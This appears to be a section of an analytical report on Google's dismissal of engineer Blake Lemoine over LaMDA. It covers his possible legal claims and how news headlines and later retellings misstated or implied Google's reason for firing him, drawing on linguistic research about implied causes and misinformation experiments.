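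The law firm MDMC's *Employee Says The Computer Program Has A Soul Employer Says You’re Suspended* explains that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the federal law on workplace discrimination, protects religious belief but not philosophical opinions or scientific conclusions. Lemoine would have had to prove that his claim about LaMDA was religious, and Google could still have won by showing that accommodating it would cause undue hardship. His statement that he had reached his conclusion as a priest would have helped his case, but his attempts to prove it by experiment would have weakened it. Even if a court accepted the belief as religious, it would not have to treat publishing a company document as religious practice.

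California also protects employees who report suspected violations of the law to a government agency or a superior. Chatterjee sued Google under this rule, section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, and for wrongful termination (Chatterjee, 2023, *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial*). In July 2023 a judge tentatively refused to throw out those claims, Bloomberg reported. Lemoine's best argument under the same rule would have concerned the documents on religious discrimination, if a court agreed that a senator's office counted as a government agency. SFist had picked out those documents as the obvious reason to suspend him, but they may be the disclosure that Google had the least freedom to punish.

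Under the California rule, an employee only has to show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. To meet that burden, Google could have pointed to the transcript.

California requires confidentiality rules to leave employees free to talk about working conditions. Google once fired a worker at Nest, its smart-home company, under its confidentiality rules after the worker complained about management on Facebook. Google later reinstated the worker and agreed to pay $27 million to settle a related lawsuit, without admitting wrongdoing (Albergotti, 2023, *Google reaches $27 million settlement in case that sparked employee activism*). Lemoine's public complaints about religious discrimination at work might have had similar protection, but a transcript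 of an unreleased chatbot is much harder to describe as talk about working conditions.

Ars Technica reported that after his dismissal, Lemoine said he was talking to lawyers about "what the appropriate next steps are". No lawsuit, agency charge or settlement has turned up.

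## How news reports and retellings changed the reason

No court or agency ruled on Lemoine's dismissal, so most people's idea of why Google fired him comes from headlines and short summaries. Reporters had Google's stated reason on the first day, and the major outlets printed it. But a small change in wording was enough to remove that reason, and readers can infer a cause even when a sentence doesn't give one.

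### From "who said" to "for saying"

Kantrowitz, who reported the news first, used the headline "Google Fires Blake Lemoine, Engineer Who Called Its AI Sentient". The Reuters headline described an engineer "who claimed its AI chatbot is sentient", and the BBC used "Google fires engineer who said AI tech has feelings". All three headlines are true, but they identify Lemoine by the one thing most readers had heard about him and don't state why Google dismissed him.

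The BBC and CNN both reported the reason Google gave. The BBC quoted Google's line about employment and data security policies six paragraphs down. CNN put it in the first sentence, reporting that Google had fired the engineer who claimed an AI system was sentient, "saying he violated employment and data security policies". By writing "saying", CNN made clear that this was Google's account and not an established fact.

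The Tech Outlook, a technology news site, ran an article that follows the BBC's almost sentence by sentence, under the headline "Google dismisses engineer for claiming that AI technology has feelings". The BBC had used the claim to describe Lemoine, but this headline gave it as Google's reason for firing him.

The article doesn't support that headline. Its first sentence still describes a developer "who claimed" that the system had feelings, and Google's policy reason appears further down. The change was probably an accident in paraphrasing, because the article also changes Google's words inside quotation marks, from "wholly unfounded" to "wholly untrue" and from "many months" to "several months". Someone rephrasing "who said" could easily have written "for claiming" without noticing the difference.

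Mashable made the same change in a headline for its own reporting, *Google fires engineer for saying its AI has a soul*. Silva wrote in her second sentence that Google had fired Lemoine "for violating employment and data security policies". Reporters often don't write their own headlines, so an editor may have introduced the contradiction. People who read only the headline saw a reason that Google never gave, and saw the religious claim about a soul in place of the one about sentience.

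Mind Matters News introduced its 2023 podcast with Lemoine by saying that he had claimed LaMDA was sentient and that "The claim got him fired." That wording is easier to defend than "fired for", because Google would not have dismissed him if he had not believed LaMDA was sentient. But the introduction does not mention that he had disclosed anything.

Other writers use "after". In a photo caption in *A.I. needs ‘a new space in our world,’ says fired Google engineer*, Mollman (2023) wrote that Lemoine "lost his job at Google last summer after claiming" that one of its systems was sentient. This is accurate, since the claim came first, but people also use "after" to mean "because", and readers of a caption have little context to tell which is meant.

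### Why readers infer a cause

Linguists have studied sentences built like the BBC's headline. *Conversational Eliciture*, by Cohen and Kehler, begins with the example "The boss fired the employee who is always late". Listeners normally infer that the boss fired the employee for being late, though the speaker hasn't given a reason. They don't draw a similar inference if the employee is instead "from Philadelphia". Cohen and Kehler call this effect eliciture because the speaker's choice of description elicits the inference.

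A speaker can add that lateness wasn't the reason without contradicting himself, so the implied cause is not part of the sentence's literal meaning. The same test shows which of the wordings journalists used about Lemoine state a cause and which only imply one.

| Wording | What it tells the reader | Can the writer add "but that wasn't the reason"? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| "who said" | Which engineer Google fired | Yes | BBC |
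| "after claiming" | Which event came first | Yes | Mollman |
| "for claiming" | Why Google fired him | No | The Tech Outlook |

Cohen and Kehler distinguish eliciture from implicature, a better-known idea from the philosopher Paul Grice. On their reading of Grice, a listener notices that a remark, taken literally, would break a rule of cooperative conversation, for example by being irrelevant, and works out what else the speaker must have meant. Eliciture can occur without any apparent violation. "Who is always late" is already useful because it identifies the employee. Listeners also infer a cause because they try to connect the parts of what they hear and know that employers fire people for lateness.

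This helps to explain how an accurate headline can leave a false impression. The BBC had good reason to describe Lemoine by his claim, since few readers would have known his name. But readers also knew that companies sometimes fire employees who embarrass them, so they could infer from the headline that Google had fired him for the claim.

A different description of Lemoine might have led readers to infer a different reason. Cohen and Kehler also consider a company that fires a manager "who has a long history of corporate awards", a description that makes the listener wonder what went wrong. "Google fires engineer who tested chatbot for bias" would have been as true as the BBC's headline, but it might have made readers suspect that Google was punishing him for working on ethics.

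Cohen and Kehler confirmed the effect in a small online experiment. They gave 17 people sentences about events such as a firing and asked them to write the next sentence. When the description of the person didn't explain the event, as with a manager hired in 2002, 75.4 percent of the continuations explained it. The figure was 65.2 percent when the description made the event surprising, and 38.9 percent when it suggested a cause, such as embezzling money. Participants apparently felt they already had the explanation and could write about something else.

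Seventeen participants is very few, although Cohen and Kehler cite other experiments that used similar sentences. They also chose descriptions that people had already judged as explaining the event or not. Nobody seems to have asked readers to judge "who said AI tech has feelings". It would probably suggest a reason for the firing, more as embezzlement does than as a hiring date does, but less strongly than embezzlement, because many people would expect an employer to tolerate an odd opinion.

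The rest of an article can strengthen the inference. After giving Google's reason for dismissing Lemoine, CNN described Google's earlier disputes over AI and wrote that Margaret Mitchell lost her job "after her outspokenness regarding Gebru". CNN didn't mention that Google had accused Mitchell of taking confidential documents. A reader who took "after" to mean "because" could easily have assumed that Google dismissed Lemoine for speaking out too.

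### Experiments on misleading headlines

*The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2014) tested what readers take away from factual news and opinion pieces when the headline stresses something other than the article's main point. According to a New Yorker summary quoted in StatsChat's *How headlines sometimes matter* (2014), readers of the factual articles more easily remembered details that matched the headline, such as a falling burglary rate, than the opposite trend that the article also reported. Their inferences still "remained sound", because they noticed that the headline was misleading and allowed for it.

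In a second experiment, Ecker and colleagues showed 47 students made-up crime reports, each with a photograph of someone such as the victim, the culprit or the prosecutor. The headline and first paragraph were sometimes about someone other than the person pictured. According to Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory*, the students generally felt more positive about the victims and prosecutors than about the culprits, but the headline still affected how they felt about the face in the photograph.

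The BBC's factual report on Lemoine put his claim in the headline and the policy reason further down. If its readers were like those in the first experiment, they would have remembered the claim better than the policy breach. But they could probably have answered correctly if asked right after reading why Google said it had fired him. People who saw only the headline did not see the policy reason, which could have corrected their impression.

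In later experiments, *The continued influence of implied and explicitly stated misinformation in news reports* compared news stories that stated a false cause for a bad outcome with stories that only implied one. A correction made readers rely less on the false cause in both conditions, but much less so when the story had only implied it. This suggests that someone who inferred from "who said" that Google fired Lemoine for his claim might be harder to correct than someone who read "for claiming".

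Neither set of experiments studied reports about Lemoine. The comparison with implied misinformation is also imperfect because the researchers knew which cause in their stories was false, whereas nobody has shown that Lemoine's claim played no part in Google's decision. Telling readers that Google gave a different reason corrects their understanding of what Google said, but it doesn't establish why Google dismissed him.

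### Reports that put the leave after the transcript

Many reports in June 2022 made a different mistake. They gave Lemoine's publication of the transcript as the reason for his leave, or at least mentioned it alongside the leave, but Google suspended him on 6 June and he didn't publish the transcript until 11 June.

Prater gave three accounts of Lemoine's leave in a short Fortune article on 12 June. In the headline and first sentence, he was on leave "after claiming" that a chatbot was sentient. In the second sentence, he was on leave after publishing transcripts. Only the last sentence, the easiest to miss, gave the reason for the leave, which was that he had violated Google's confidentiality policy.

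The next day Fortune (2022) gave a better explanation in an article about AI researchers who rejected Lemoine's claim. It attributed the leave to leaks of confidential information and to "provocative actions", such as trying to hire a lawyer for LaMDA and talking to members of the House Judiciary Committee. But on 23 June, in a Fortune article meant to correct the record about the lawyer, Lodewick again wrote that the leave had followed the transcripts.

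NPR, which had interviewed Lemoine, correctly gave Google's confidentiality policy as the reason for his leave. But it wrote that Google had put him on leave "since his post and a Washington Post profile". The profile can't have come first, because it reported the leave.

Live Science also gave the policy reason but said the suspension came on Monday 13 June, "after sharing transcripts". The leave had begun a week earlier, on Monday 6 June, and a writer working from weekend news reports could easily have picked the wrong Monday.

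People probably reversed the order because most of them learned about the claim, the transcript and the leave on the same day, 11 June, and the leave sounds like the end of the story. A charge of breaching confidentiality also makes readers look for a leak, and the transcript was the only one everybody could read. Lemoine's conversations with outsiders before 6 June were harder to describe, and nobody had published a record of them.

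The mistake doesn't consistently favour either side. It helps Google because posting a confidential document online is an obvious breach. But it also makes the leave look like punishment for speaking to the public, when Lemoine had at that point spoken only to particular people outside the company. Some of them worked for the government, and a reader might think worse of Google for suspending him over those conversations than over the transcript.

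Other reports got the order of events right. On 13 June, Bloomberg Law reported that Google had put Lemoine on leave for sharing confidential information with third parties. IT World Canada's *Google AI engineer put on leave for violating privacy policy* mentioned the documents he gave a senator's office the day before his leave and the list of outside contacts he had given Google.

IT World Canada made two smaller mistakes. It called the rule at issue a privacy policy, which usually concerns personal data, though the article itself explained that the rule was about confidentiality. It also said, citing the Washington Post, that Google had put Lemoine on leave "not for those views" but for the breach. The Post could report Google's stated reason for the leave, but it couldn't rule out that managers were also tired of his views. Omitting "Google said" presents a stated reason as an established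 one, which is a milder form of the mistake in "for claiming".

### Later retellings

*Sentience and Sensibility*, a 2022 editorial in Linux Pro Magazine, gave Google's stated reason as breach of a confidentiality agreement and added that "few observers could separate the termination from Lemoine's announcement". That seems right as a description of public opinion, but the observers need not have been careless, since some had read Google's reason and didn't believe it.

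By 2026, writing about machine consciousness often opened with the affair. The examples below show how differently writers describe the dismissal, but there are too few to show which version is most common.

Parker (2026) opens *The LaMDA Moment* with the simple version, that Google fired Lemoine "for claiming" that LaMDA was sentient. A few lines later, the essay says Google placed him on leave "after he claimed" that LaMDA was sentient, so the claim appears to be the reason for both decisions. The essay was published on a small website and credits Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 as co-author.

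Two academic papers give the order of events but no reason for the dismissal. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* correctly mentions that Lemoine revealed the transcripts before his employment ended. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) reverses the order of his leave and the transcripts' release, which Bloomberg had reported correctly more than four years earlier. According to the paper, Lemoine released the transcripts and "was suspended within days and dismissed the following month". Since the paper gives no policy reason, a reader is likely to conclude that Google suspended him for what he had just published, or for believing it.

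*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) describes Lemoine's public claim and then reports that Google put him on leave and "subsequently fired him for policy violations". It doesn't say what the violations were or that Google was the one alleging them, but it does show that the dismissal was not officially about sentience.

A writer can include the policy reason and then give it little weight, as the paper does next. It argues that people should ask what obligations Google's design choices created, instead of whether LaMDA was conscious. To set this up, it treats Lemoine's declaration and Google's response as opposite answers to one question: "Lemoine answered yes. Google answered no." Google gave that answer when it reviewed his evidence and in its public statements. But the paper puts the answer straight after the leave and the dismissal, so readers can easily take those actions as part of Google's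 reply.

Retellings probably omit the disclosures so often because a writer discussing whether a chatbot could be conscious needs only Lemoine's claim and Google's denial. The dismissal makes the disagreement more dramatic, but the lawyer, the senator's office and the reporter who typed to the chatbot aren't relevant to the question. Leaving them out is reasonable if the writer also leaves the reason for the dismissal open, as *Three frameworks for AI mentality* does, but misleading if the writer says Google dismissed Lemoine for his claim.
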